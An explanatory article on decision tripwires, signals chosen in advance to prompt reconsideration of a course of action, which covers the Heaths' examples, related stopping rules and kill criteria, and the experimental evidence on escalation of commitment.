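# Decision tripwires: signals set in advance to reconsider a course of action

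## What a decision tripwire is

A decision tripwire is a date, limit or sign that people choose at the start of a course of action. When it arrives, they must pause and decide again whether to continue. In *Making great decisions*, Heath and Sibony (2013) give the example of a company entering a new region that says if it does not win more than 20 percent of the market in its first year, "we'll revisit our idea of entering the Southern market." The 20 percent is the threshold, the measured value that sets off the tripwire. Managers who adopt this tripwire commit to holding a discussion they might otherwise never get round to, but they don't commit to leaving the region.

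The term comes from *Decisive*, a 2013 book on decision-making by the brothers Chip Heath, a professor of organizational behavior at Stanford, and Dan Heath, then a fellow at Duke University's center for social entrepreneurship. The Heaths argue that knowing about one's biases does little to cure them and that a routine can do more. Their routine has four steps, whose initials spell WRAP. *The WRAP process* (Heath and Heath, 2013), a one-page summary, matches each step with the error it counters. "Widen your options" counters narrow framing, the habit of treating a decision as a yes-or-no choice about one proposal. "Reality-test your assumptions" counters confirmation bias, the tendency to collect evidence that supports what one already believes. "Attain distance before deciding" counters short-term emotion, and "Prepare to be wrong" counters overconfidence about the future. Tripwires belong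 to this last step. The choice has been made by then and may well be a bad one, so the remaining question is what would make people reconsider it.

### Autopilot and escalation

The Heaths use "autopilot" to mean continuing a course of action without deciding to. They give the minor example of peeling a banana. Most people start from the top because they always have, and nothing has prompted them to try the other end. Autopilot does more damage when the course costs money and conditions change slowly, because no single day looks different enough from the day before to prompt a decision.

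Escalation of commitment is a related but more active failure, in which people persist with a failing course, or put more into it, because they have already committed to it. Much of the pressure to continue comes from sunk costs, which are the money, time and effort already spent that no later choice can recover. A sunk cost is the same whether a project continues or ends, so it is not a reason to do either, though that can be hard to accept after two years of work.

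A decision tripwire needs four things. First, there has to be a course of action under way, which can include a policy of staying out of something. Second, there has to be a signal that people can observe, preferably one that supporters and critics will read the same way. "Market share below 20 percent" leaves much less room for argument than "poor sales." Third, people have to choose the signal early, before they have much to defend. Fourth, someone must have a duty to re-examine the decision when the signal appears. If nobody has to respond when market share comes in at 15 percent, the 20 percent threshold is not a tripwire.

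### Dates, budgets and patterns

According to CultureMap Houston's *Best friends & brown M&M's*, Dan Heath told an audience that a tripwire could be a calendar date, a budget or some other metric. Dates are the simplest because nobody has to measure anything. A musician who expected a recording contract within six months only has to check the calendar. The drawback is that the date arrives regardless of how the project is going.

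A budget responds to events, at least to the extent that a project in trouble spends money faster and reaches its limit sooner. It works through partition, which means dividing a resource into portions so that using the next one requires a new decision. The back matter of *Decisive*, Heath Brothers' *Next Steps* (2013), suggests wording for offices that cannot bring themselves to drop a bad project. The project gets "six more months, or $250,000 in additional investment," and if it has not turned around by then, "we'll rethink it." Whichever limit is reached first triggers the review.

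Some tripwires are patterns with no numerical threshold. At Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, nurses had instructions to call a rapid-response team whenever a patient worried them. The worry itself is the signal, so nobody has to confirm it first, and the rule gives a nurse the right to interrupt. But the rule is vague. Managers cannot forecast how often the team will get a call, and afterwards they cannot easily say whether a nurse who kept quiet broke the rule.

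Good news can set off a tripwire too. The management writer Peter Drucker urged executives to watch for "unexpected success", since new products often find customers and uses their makers never intended. Upjohn sold the drug minoxidil for high blood pressure until patients reported new hair on their arms and backs, and its scientists then turned it into the baldness treatment Rogaine. That discovery owed more to alert scientists than to a signal chosen in advance. The Heaths advise preparing people to notice such surprises, for instance by asking staff to speak up when a customer uses the product in a way nobody planned.

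Tripwires can also make people bolder. The Heaths recommend that readers who find their own choices too cautious set a date or a budget that makes the worst case tolerable. In one of their examples, a spouse wants to start a topiary-sculpture business. If the couple agrees on a sum, neither has to worry about the business until the money is gone. But a limit caps the loss only if people stop when they reach it. If they reconsider instead, they may decide to spend more, so the limit caps only the amount they can lose without making a new decision.

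### The Mixed Chicks lawsuit

The book illustrates this difference with a lawsuit. Kim Etheredge and Wendi Levy owned Mixed Chicks, a maker of hair products for mixed-race women with annual revenues of $5 million. In February 2011 they learned that Sally Beauty Supply, a retailer with revenues of $3 billion, had begun selling a similar line, Mixed Silk, at about half the price. Experts estimated that suing would cost $250,000 to $500,000 a year, possibly for years. The founders sued in March. The Heaths suspected that the founders had decided out of anger, and feared that a suit with no clear end would drain the company's cash and the founders' energy. They suggested that the founders could have promised themselves to spend no more than $750,000, or to let the suit run no longer than 18 months.

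The founders would reach the budget limit before the date only if the suit cost more than the experts estimated. At $500,000 a year, they would spend $750,000 in a year and a half and reach both limits together. At $250,000 a year, the money would last three years, so they would reach the date first, with $375,000 spent. The Heaths thought it was possible that the experts had guessed too low, and imagined a true cost of $1 million a year. At that rate, the founders would reach the budget limit after nine months.

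The Heaths described the suit as ongoing when their book went to press, but it was over by the time the book reached readers in March 2013. *David Can Beat Goliath in the Trademark World… Just Ask Mixed Chicks!* (Weller, 2012) reports that a federal jury awarded Mixed Chicks $839,535 in actual damages and $7,275,000 in punitive damages on November 2, 2012. On November 29, Sally Beauty agreed to pay $8.5 million, a little more than the award, to avoid further hearings on legal fees and on its profits from the line.

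The eighteen-month limit, counted from March 2011, expired in September 2012, weeks before the verdict. It is unknown whether the founders had also spent more than $750,000. According to MadameNoire's *Mixed Chicks Founders Face Copycat Dilemma*, they would not disclose their spending, though they had postponed plans to expand abroad. At that point they expected a trial on May 15, well within the time limit, but it took place about five months later.

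Now take the 18 months as an order to stop, which is how the Heaths worded it. In September the founders would have had to drop the case or accept whatever Sally Beauty was offering. They had found its offers unsatisfactory, according to Project RACE's *Mixed Chicks Win Legal Battle* (2012), a repost of an article from the magazine *Corporate Counsel*. Taken as an order to review, the same limit would have sent them back to the arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *A* the likely award, *C* the cost still to come and *S* the best settlement on the table. In money terms, going on beats settling when

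*pA* − *C* > *S*.

That line leaves out everything spent before September because that money is sunk. Suppose the last two months, including the trial, were going to cost $250,000, three times the experts' top rate, and the founders hoped only for actual damages and had no offer worth counting. They would then need about a 30 percent chance of winning. They could not have known the jury's figure, and they had heard warnings that the case was not a sure win. But a review would have had them make estimates like these as the trial approached, whereas a stop would have ended the case without any.

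The verdict doesn't show which instruction would have been wiser. The Heaths themselves say that a decision can't be judged by its outcome, since winning at roulette doesn't make someone a genius. Roughly nine-tenths of the award was punitive, and that part depended on the jury finding that Sally Beauty had acted willfully and with malice, oppression or fraud. A different jury might have left the founders with very little. The worry about the toll was also fair. One of the founders told Wilhelmsen (2015) that it had been a "difficult, stressful, depressing 19 months," though she said she would make the same choice again. A review also depends on who conducts it. Etheredge said the case was about the principle for both founders, and people who feel that way in March will probably still feel that way in September. An order to stop protects them by overriding their reasons for continuing, but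 in this case some of those reasons were good.

### Van Halen, Zappos and Kodak

The Heaths' best-known example comes from the rock band Van Halen, which toured with a large and technically demanding show. The band's contract with each venue included an Article 126, placed deep among the technical specifications, that banned brown M&Ms backstage. When the singer, David Lee Roth, arrived, he would check the candy bowl, and if he saw a brown M&M he demanded a line check of the entire production. Business of Software's *The truth about Van Halen's M&M Rider* reprints the passage from *Decisive*.

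This fits the definition well. The show was under way, the band had chosen the sign beforehand, anyone could see it, and it led to a full check. Unusually, the sign had no connection with the danger. Roth had planted it to find out whether the crew had read the contract, and he treated careless reading as evidence of careless wiring. The absence of brown M&Ms didn't show that the wiring was safe, since a crew could pick out the candy and still get the wiring wrong. The text of Article 126 allowed Van Halen to cancel the show and receive full compensation, but in Roth's account he used the clause to order an inspection.

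Zappos, the online retailer, pays new employees to quit. The Heaths' summary gives the sum as $1,000. A Learning Day's *The $4000 false decision* (2015), a retelling of the case, gives $4,000 and places the offer in the second week, after a week of customer-service training that even a chief financial officer has to take. About 2 percent accept. The offer makes each recruit decide again on a date fixed in advance, before anyone has put much effort into the job. But it stretches the definition of a tripwire, and is closer to a test of commitment with a set date. Everyone gets the offer in the second week, whether or not the job is going badly. The employer sets the date, though the recruit makes the decision. Zappos also pays recruits to choose one of the two answers, while an ordinary review wouldn't change the payoffs.

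The Heaths argue that Kodak's executives could have used a tripwire to prompt a bolder response to digital photography. A reader's notes on *Decisive* give a hypothetical version: "When the market is 10% digital, we will reconsider our investment." According to the notes, staying out of digital may have been right in the 1980s, and the mistake came in the late 1990s. The example is a good one because it includes a course of action, a threshold and a duty to reconsider, and it suits a change so gradual that no particular year would have forced executives to reconsider.

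The Kodak example shows how to word a tripwire, but it is poor evidence that one would have saved the company. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, a study of the decisions Kodak's managers made as the transition approached, rejects the idea that the company was locked into its identity as a film manufacturer. Kodak put billions of dollars into copiers, pharmaceuticals and digital photography between the 1970s and the 1990s, and it held the top market share in digital cameras in the mid-2000s, so it was not running on autopilot. The study points instead to feedback, uncertainty, adjustment costs and luck, and a 10 percent threshold would have done little about the last two.

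### Stopping rules, kill criteria and other relatives

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a project must end without further deliberation. In Lux Capital's *Why Quitters Are Heroes with Quit Author Annie Duke*, Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, gives the example of the 1 p.m. turnaround time on Everest. Climbers who have not reached the summit by then must turn back, even if they are a hundred feet short, because those who arrive later run too high a risk of descending the narrow Southeast Ridge in the dark. It would make no sense to use a tripwire here, because a tired climber within sight of the top is about the worst person to review the decision, and a wrong answer could be fatal. Etheredge and Levy, by contrast, had lawyers to consult and weeks to think.

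Duke's term, from her book *Quit* (2022), is "kill criteria". The San Diego Union-Tribune's *Do you know when to quit?* reports her nickname for them, "unlesses", because you need to stop unless certain things happen by a certain time. She told the podcast Coaching for Leaders that the best ones combine a state and a date, and that people should set them before the emotions of the moment can sway them. Her template, which the site Quotewise reproduces, ends with "I'll quit." With that wording, a kill criterion is a stopping rule. The Heaths' market-share sentence has the same state and the same kind of date, and is a tripwire only because it ends in "revisit".

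In practice, the distinction between a stopping rule and a tripwire is less strict. Russell reports in *Goals Should Come With a Warning* that Duke also tells planners to keep checking costs against benefits, re-evaluate their kill criteria and set new ones. Doing this at regular intervals updates the stopping rule, but doing it on the day a criterion comes due turns that criterion back into a tripwire, though with quitting as the default.

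A premortem comes earlier than any of these. The members of a team imagine that a year has passed and their decision has failed completely, and they explain why. This gives them a list of dangers, which they still have to turn into signals, and they have to agree on what each signal requires them to do. Wharton Executive Education (2023) describes a technology company that ran a premortem on a new analytics system for an aviation program. The team worked out what to watch for during the project and which problems might be too hard to overcome. It made those problems its kill criteria and planned for the others.

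People can break a stopping rule they impose on themselves, but a binding precommitment takes that choice away. If Etheredge and Levy had placed $750,000 in an account for their lawyers and signed away the power to add to it, they could not have paid for another month in court even if they had changed their minds in September 2012. A tripwire at $750,000 would have left them free to spend more, and required them only to decide whether to do so.

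## The argument for tripwires and the research the Heaths cite

The case for tripwires rests on four claims: people often continue a course of action without deciding to, they interpret bad news too favorably once they have committed, a signal set in advance interrupts them, and they choose better after reconsidering than they would have by carrying on. The argument needs all four. If people who drift are usually right to stay on course, the interruption only wastes their time. If they bring the same bias to the review, they will decide to continue.

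The Heaths don't lay out the argument this way, but the endnotes to their tripwire chapter cite research on deadlines, partitions, budgets and hospitals. The notes contain little on how people interpret bad news, so the evidence for that claim has to come from older work on sunk costs.

### Continuing without deciding

One of the book's practice cases concerns a woman the Heaths call Sophia, who lived in Fort Wayne, Indiana, and had begun to doubt that she would meet a husband there. For a year or two she had thought about moving to Chicago. She believed her boss would agree, and a colleague already commuted from there. She never decided to stay in Fort Wayne, but she stayed because she kept putting off the question. She eventually resolved to go, but she still hadn't moved when the book went to press, and the Heaths remark that "maybe she needs a tripwire."

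Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir measured this kind of drift in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). They offered students $5 to fill in and return a long questionnaire, and gave them five days, three weeks or no deadline at all. The return rates were 60, 42 and 25 percent, according to *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (Knowles, Servátka and colleagues, 2021). Students with no deadline could still have returned the questionnaire within five days, so the extra time can't have made the offer worse. Most likely, many of them put it aside and never came back to it.

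Tversky and Shafir's main claim was that people defer a choice more often when the options conflict. Researchers have since run 40 replications with 26,703 participants, and the results cast doubt on that claim. Those replications didn't test the effect of deadlines, but Knowles and colleagues did, and their results only partly agree with the original. They wrote to 3,276 people on the New Zealand electoral roll, asking each to complete a five-minute online survey in return for a $10 donation to charity. The response rate was 6.59 percent with a one-week deadline, 5.53 percent with a one-month deadline, and 8.32 percent with no deadline.

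Most of that difference appeared in the first three days, when the researchers received 41 responses from people with no deadline, 34 from people with a week, and only 21 from people with a month. They suggest that people given a month feel free to procrastinate. They also note that their letter may have served as a reminder, and that people may interpret the lack of a deadline differently when the money goes to someone else. The one-month result is awkward for anyone setting a date as a tripwire, because a promise to review a project "by the end of next year" could make people less likely to think about it before then.

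The Heaths take another example from *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003). Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, which funds academic research, stopped setting deadlines for grant proposals. Researchers then submitted fewer proposals, even though they could apply at any time. But the example covers only one funder before and after one change, and the number of proposals doesn't measure their quality. The old deadlines may have prompted hurried applications of little value.

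### Cookies and envelopes

Partitions are more like a budget tripwire than deadlines are, because they break up something people are already doing, while deadlines make people start. A Learning Day's *Partitioned cookies* (2015) summarises the studies that the Heaths use. In the best known, the marketing researchers Amar Cheema and Dilip Soman gave each participant a box of 24 cookies and asked how long it took to finish them. People with loose cookies took six days on average, and people with individually wrapped cookies took 24 days. Opening a wrapper takes almost no effort, but it gives people a moment to notice that they are about to eat another cookie.

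Partitions have limits. In Washington University's *Control the urge to splurge*, Cheema warned that people grow used to small packs and may start eating several at a sitting. He said partitions work well when they are new and when people are trying to cut down. Lee Anne Fennell, a legal scholar, cites a similar result in which wrapping chocolates seemed to slow the people who had said they wanted to eat less. A manager who is attached to a failing project has no such wish to cut down, and may approve one round of funding after another. The participants in the cookie study did eat more slowly, but that was a better choice only if they had been eating too fast.

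A later field study avoids that problem because all the participating households had said they would like to save more. For *Earmarking and Partitioning* (2011), Soman and Cheema worked with the households of 146 labourers at a construction project in rural India. Each labourer earned 670 rupees a week in cash, and the nearby townships had no banks. The households had been saving less than 1 percent of their income on average. A financial planner gave each household a weekly savings target of 40 or 80 rupees. Every Saturday a social worker sealed that amount in one envelope or split it between two, and some envelopes carried photographs of the family's children. The households could open the envelopes if they needed the money.

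Over 14 weeks, households with one envelope saved an average of 241 rupees and households with two saved 414. But the second envelope didn't make people less likely to open the first. Among households with plain envelopes and the lower target, those with one envelope left it sealed in 36 percent of weeks, and those with two left both sealed in 35 percent. The households with two envelopes saved more because they often opened only one.

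People who had broken the seal on a single envelope tended to keep spending, and a larger sum gave them more to spend. Households with 80 rupees in one envelope saved 211 rupees over the whole period, less than the 269 saved by households with 40. When the money was split between envelopes, households with 80 rupees saved more than those with 40, 456 rupees compared with 373. The result favours several small limits over one large limit, because people who have passed their only limit have no further limit to make them pause.

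The evidence is weaker than those differences suggest. To keep households from discussing the study with each other, Soman and Cheema assigned them to conditions in geographic and social clusters, but their analysis treats each household as independent. If one cluster was already thriftier than another, some of that difference would appear to be an effect of the envelopes.

It is also unclear whether anyone re-examined a decision. In the magazine article that the Heaths cite, Soman attributes the savings to guilt, saying that people felt worse about taking money from two envelopes than from one. The journal paper more cautiously reports that a survey of Americans about a hypothetical car purchase points towards guilt, but that the field study couldn't separate guilt from the effect of keeping the savings goal in view. If guilt was the main cause, the labourers were obeying a rule, which is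 more like following a stopping rule than responding to a tripwire.

### Reading bad news after committing

The classic experiment on escalation is Barry Staw's, from 1976. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports that business students who felt responsible for an earlier decision that had lost money put more into the same option than students whose earlier decision had paid off. This is striking because one would expect failure to make people invest less. But the result shows only what the students did with the money, not how they interpreted the loss. They may have understood that the investment was failing and put in more money to avoid admitting it.

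Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, but faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10 percent. In another group, only 10 of 60 agreed to spend $1 million to start developing such a plane against the same rival.

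The researchers then gave both versions to new students and asked them to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Students whose company had already invested gave an average of 41, and the others gave 34. This is the most direct support for the claim that committed people interpret bad news too favorably, but the effect is modest. The share of students willing to spend differed by almost 70 percentage points between the two versions, while the estimates differed by seven. Even the committed students, on average, thought failure more likely than success. Arkes and Blumer say they don't know whether the higher estimate leads people to invest or whether people adopt it afterwards to justify investing.

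Another problem is that the committed students were finishing a $10 million plane, while the others were starting a $1 million plane, which might well be a worse product. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and ran the second version again with a price of $10 million. Once more, 10 students agreed and 50 refused. But those students had to pay the full $10 million, so neither comparison group was offered the committed students' bargain, a $10 million plane for a further $1 million. The follow-up also repeated only the decision, not the estimates, so the seven-point gap in the estimates could reflect a reasonable belief that the more expensive plane would sell better.

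Arkes and Blumer ran a cleaner experiment at the Ohio University Theater, where they randomly charged season-ticket buyers either the full $15 or a price reduced by $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, while the discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. All the buyers held the same tickets, so the price they had paid should have made no difference. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly. The effect of a sunk cost seems to fade with time, but a project that spends money every month keeps renewing it.

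For why the pull exists at all, Arkes and Blumer turn to an explanation by the economist Richard Thaler. Someone has paid *p* for a football ticket, and on the day there is a blizzard. Let *L*(*x*) be how much a loss of *x* hurts. In prospect theory, a leading account of how people weigh gains and losses, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Let *c* be the cost of sitting through the storm, and suppose the game is worth exactly *L*(*c*), so that a person with a free ticket wouldn't mind either way. The person who paid compares going, worth *L*(*c*) − *L*(*c* + *p*), with staying home, worth −*L*(*p*). Going wins when

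*L*(*c*) + *L*(*p*) > *L*(*c* + *p*),

and that is always true if successive losses hurt less and less. The storm feels milder on top of the money already lost.

If that is right, a signal can make people reconsider without making them think clearly. A founder who has already lost $750,000 on a lawsuit will feel the loss of another $250,000 less than someone who has spent nothing, even after the signal. Instruction may not help much either, since Arkes and Blumer found the effect just as strong in students who had taken economics. A reviewer who hasn't lost anything is more likely to help.

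### When a budget ends a good project

Chip Heath studied the opposite mistake, stopping too soon, almost two decades before *Decisive*. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995), he argued that people set mental budgets for projects and track spending against them. When the budget runs out, they may stop even though continuing would pay.

Suppose a company budgets $100,000 to develop a product that it expects to bring in $150,000. It spends the whole budget and finds that it needs another $30,000 to finish. The company should finish, because it would now be spending only $30,000 to bring in the expected $150,000. Someone who looks only at the budget would close the project because the money has run out.

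The airline students kept spending because they had already spent so much, and people who follow a mental budget stop for the same reason. Both let past spending decide whether they spend more. Heath's finding is encouraging for budget tripwires because it suggests that people notice when they reach a budget and respond. But it also suggests that they may stop just because the budget is spent, without considering whether more spending is worthwhile. The $750,000 limit in the Mixed Chicks case invites this error if it is treated as an order to stop.

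### Signals that interrupt

An experiment by Dmitry Taubinsky (2014), which Knowles and colleagues describe, provides some evidence that a well-timed signal works. People registered for a survey that they could not complete until at least the next day, and had either two or 21 days to do it. A reminder raised completion by 15 percentage points under the short deadline and by 31 points under the long one. It brought back an intention that people had let slip. But a tripwire has to make people question something they agreed to, which is harder than reminding them to do it.

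People who set a signal early also decide what it will mean, which should make it harder to explain away later. In one of the Heaths' practice cases, a sales rep named Tom insists that government customers will buy if the price comes down, and his manager doubts it. The Heaths suggest letting Tom offer discounts, with an agreement that if he closes no deal in two months, both of them will try a different approach. Without the agreement, Tom could look at two empty months and conclude that government sales take time. With it, he would have to go back on his word to argue that. This is perhaps the best reason to set a signal in advance, though it rests more on common sense than on any experiment in the chapter's notes.

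The Heaths' strongest real-world case is the rapid-response team at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital. Such teams predate the book by many years. Acworth, Ryan and colleagues (2024) note in *Effect of introduction of a rapid response system* that the Royal Children's Hospital in Brisbane adopted a rapid-response system in 1994. The idea depends on patients showing signs of trouble before their hearts stop. The most common reasons for calling a team at one Australian hospital were low blood oxygen (41 percent), low blood pressure (28 percent) and altered consciousness (23 percent), according to *Emergency critical care*, a review of care for patients who deteriorate outside intensive care. A nurse can check these signs against thresholds on a chart.

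The Heaths take their evidence of results from Paul Sharek and colleagues (2007), who compared deaths and emergency calls for arrests at Lucile Packard before and after the team began work, and found that both fell. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the team was responsible. A hospital that introduces such a team is usually worried about safety and may be training staff and watching patients more closely at the same time. Its patients may also be less sick in the later period, and a hospital that acts after an unusually bad year will probably see some improvement whatever it does.

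Results at other hospitals vary, as one would expect if such things matter. *Impact of Rapid Response Teams on Pediatric Care* reports 24 arrests outside intensive care before a hospital introduced its team and none among 1,674 patients afterwards. It also cites a study in which the rate fell from 0.19 to 0.17 per 1,000. The true effect there could have been anything from a halving to an increase of more than 60 percent. A meta-analysis it cites found an average reduction of 38 percent, with a plausible range of 16 to 54 percent. Pooling the studies makes the average more precise but doesn't remove a bias they share.

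The MERIT trial (2005) dealt with that bias by randomly assigning whole Australian hospitals to introduce a team or carry on as before. Staff in hospitals with teams called for emergency help much more often, so the signals interrupted people as tripwires are meant to. But the trial did not find significantly fewer cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care, taken together, in those hospitals.

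One explanation is that staff often saw the signs and still didn't call. *Emergency critical care* cites a systematic review in which the best results came from mature, dedicated teams that staff had to call when a patient met the criteria. Wards also have an advantage over boardrooms because the nurse who calls the team hands the patient to people who did not choose the earlier treatment and have no reason to defend it, while managers who reach a tripwire usually review their own decision.

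## Tests of limits set in advance, and how they fail

Psychologists have tested limits set in advance since at least 1992, with conflicting results. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project was failing. One of the three most effective was setting a minimum target that would lead to a change of policy if the project missed it. The other two were making failure less threatening and judging people on how they reached a decision rather than on its outcome.

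FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021). The attempt failed, but it tested the effect of accountability, so it doesn't count against minimum targets. The atlas lists no attempt to repeat the part of the study on minimum targets.

### Who sets the limit

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) found that senior executives in their experiments had a strong tendency to stay with failing new products, and they tested five ways to reduce it. Giving the executives better information helped little, as did having them commit at launch to a decision rule of their own. Committing them to a rule set by someone else helped more, and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better still, but neither removed the bias.

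This complicates the Heaths' argument, because in many of their examples people choose their own limits. Executives who write their own rule may choose a lenient one, or feel entitled to change it later. Lee and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with goals in a study of 208 participants. Participants escalated most when they had set the goal themselves, less when someone had assigned it, and least when they had inherited it, according to a literature review in Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*.

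### A near miss

A limit set by someone else can also make things worse, as Liang (2021) found with 128 MBA students in *The goal is attainable*. The students read about a company that made emission valves for cars and was considering a new one. The new valve required a $2.5 million machine and might win 40 percent of the market by the end of its first year. About half the students decided whether to launch the valve, and the others took over a product that someone else had launched. In each group, some students read that the valve's market share had to be at least 25 percent, while the rest read nothing about a minimum.

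All of them then learned that the valve had 25.25 percent of the market after one year and 23.75 percent after two, and decided whether to continue. Under the rule, the company should have stopped. Stopping was also the better choice according to the financial forecast, since closing the project was worth $669,466 and staying in the market had an expected value of $257,183.

Liang left out five students who had refused to launch the valve. Among the rest, 72.6 percent of those with the 25 percent rule chose to continue, compared with 50.8 percent of those without it. The students also rated, on nine-point scales, how bad the results were and how attainable the company's objective was.

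| Students | Chose to continue | How bad the results seemed | How attainable the goal seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched the valve, had the rule | 76.7% | 3.74 | 6.02 |
| Launched the valve, no rule | 66.7% | 4.60 | 5.56 |
| Took over the valve, had the rule | 68.8% | 4.64 | 5.57 |
| Took over the valve, no rule | 35.5% | 5.44 | 4.53 |

Most of the effect came from the students who took over the valve. Among them, the rule almost doubled the share who continued, while the ten-point difference among the students who had launched the valve could easily be due to chance. Boulding and colleagues had got their best results from new decision makers and from rules set by others, but in Liang's experiment a new decision maker helped only when there was no rule.

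Liang's explanation is that the students started treating 25 percent as the goal. A share of 23.75 percent is far below the forecast of 40 percent but just under the minimum of 25 percent, and people try harder when they are close to a goal. In a second experiment, with a minimum of 10 percent and a final share of 9.5 percent, 60 percent of students continued under the rule and 42.9 percent continued without it. This evidence is weaker because the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the percentages and test statistics fit a sample of 94 students, although 121 should have remained after exclusions.

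Both experiments used a near miss. If the share had dropped to 12 percent against a minimum of 25, the rule might have made students more willing to stop. Boulding and colleagues found that effect with the case that Liang partly adapted.

### Planning to think and planning to act

In *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) came close to comparing an order to stop with an order to review, which none of these experiments does. They told 183 people in Hamburg that they were taking a general-knowledge test, and let them choose whether to see one, two or three questions on each screen. Everyone had to justify the choice in writing, because earlier research had found that this makes people stick to it. One group then repeated the plan, "If I receive disappointing feedback, then I'll switch my strategy!" Another planned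 to respond to disappointing feedback by thinking about how things had been going. A third group resolved only to use the best strategy, and a fourth made no plan.

The researchers faked the scores so that everyone appeared to succeed on half of the first ten screens. On the next ten, the scores showed some people succeeding nine times and others only once. Participants then received a report that rated their performance on the first ten screens between poor and moderate, and could change their strategy or keep it.

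Among people with no plan, 39 percent changed strategy after a decline and 32 percent after an improvement. Among people who had planned to switch, the figures were 58 and 57 percent, so they ignored how the last ten screens had gone. People who had planned to think took those results into account, and 70 percent changed after a decline compared with 35 percent after an improvement.

This is the best experimental support for a tripwire of the Heaths' kind, though each group had only about 23 people and they could change strategy without penalty. A review also takes time. In a second experiment, 48 people imagined choosing a way to commute and then hearing that they were often late. When they had only 5.5 seconds to answer, the average willingness to switch rose from 4.50 to 6.67 out of 7 among people who had planned to switch, but did not rise among people who had planned to think.

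Reviews look less useful when stopping means accepting a loss. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017), in *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*, studied investors' habit of selling assets that have risen in value more readily than those that have fallen. In the experiment, which their 2016 working paper describes in detail, 72 participants traded six assets whose prices rose by 6 percent or fell by 5 percent each round. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, so a falling price suggested that the asset was unlikely to rise and gave participants little reason to keep it.

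One group bought and sold only by hand. A second group could also set price limits at which the computer would sell for them. A third group could set the same limits, but the computer only told them when a price reached one, and they had to decide whether to sell. The third arrangement is very close to a tripwire.

On average, people with automatic selling sold 25.2 percent of the losing assets they had a chance to sell, compared with 5.0 percent for people with reminders and 5.9 percent for people with no limits. All three groups sold about 14 percent of their winning assets. The reminders made no detectable difference, even though most people in that group had set limits.

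People could have avoided the automatic sales by changing their limits in any round, or reversed them by buying back an asset at the price the computer had just sold it for, but they didn't. The researchers conclude that people can commit to taking a loss before it happens but are reluctant to take it once it has. One weakness is that the reminder group took part in a separate session, so only the other two groups were randomly assigned.

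A manager with a failing project is more like these investors than like the people taking the quiz, because ending the project means admitting a loss. The investors' results suggest stopping projects by default once they reach the threshold, so that continuing takes a new decision. This would still allow a review, but none of these experiments tested such an arrangement.

### Reviews at Sony Ericsson

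Many companies use a stage-gate process, which works much like a series of tripwires. A project has to pass a review, or gate, before it receives the next part of its budget. In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied how projects survived these reviews at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker.

At the early gates, high uncertainty made it hard for reviewers to show that a business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing the project, which discouraged them from updating the business case. When they did revise it downwards, the project attracted more attention within the company, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company.

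The last pattern is surprising, since a tripwire is supposed to work by attracting attention. Senior managers who take an interest in a struggling project may try to rescue it. The projects that attracted attention may also have been the important ones, which the company would have been slow to cancel anyway.

The early gates suggest that a threshold works better when it is based on something that has already happened, such as the number of network operators that have ordered the phone, because a team has less room to argue about it. A team can defend almost any forecast of profits two years away, so a threshold based on that forecast will rarely force a review.

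### Six failures and their remedies

The simplest way to defeat a tripwire is to change the threshold after reaching it. A team may decide that the original was too strict and set another. Sometimes the team is right, because it knows more than it did at the start. AI developers have also revised the thresholds in their own safety policies, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or is an excuse to continue.

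The best-tested remedy is to let someone else decide whether to continue. Besides the experiment with executives, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* found conditional support in a working organization for separating the first decision from later ones. The remedy assumes that people escalate because they feel responsible for the original choice, as Staw's 1976 experiment suggested, but attempts to repeat that experiment have had uneven results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one failed replication and one with mixed results, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

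Another remedy is to require a written reason for any change to the threshold. None of these researchers tested it, and it may not work. Henderson and colleagues had people justify their choices in writing to make those choices harder to give up, so a manager who defends a looser limit in writing may come to believe in it more firmly. The closest evidence comes from research on holding people accountable for how they decide, but that part of Simonson and Staw's study failed to replicate. A written reason would probably do more good if it went to an outsider who could refuse the change.

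Liang's students show how a threshold can become the goal. Liang advises companies to refocus decision makers on the original goal, which at the valve company would mean reporting the 40 percent forecast next to the 25 percent minimum. The advice is sensible, but Liang didn't test it.

The same case shows how slow harm can continue without setting off a tripwire. After one year the valve had 25.25 percent of the market, about 15 points below the forecast, but the rule didn't require any action. If the share had stayed there, the company could have gone on for years without a review. A review on a fixed date, such as every January, would prevent this because it would happen whatever the market share. The deadline experiments support adding a date only indirectly, and none of the studies above compared a threshold alone with a threshold and a date.

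People can also game the measure. Tom, the Heaths' sales rep, could meet his two-month deadline by selling one small order at a ruinous discount, but that sale would not show whether government customers will buy at a price the company can accept. A second measure, such as the profit on each sale, would reveal the discount. These studies did not test this remedy either.

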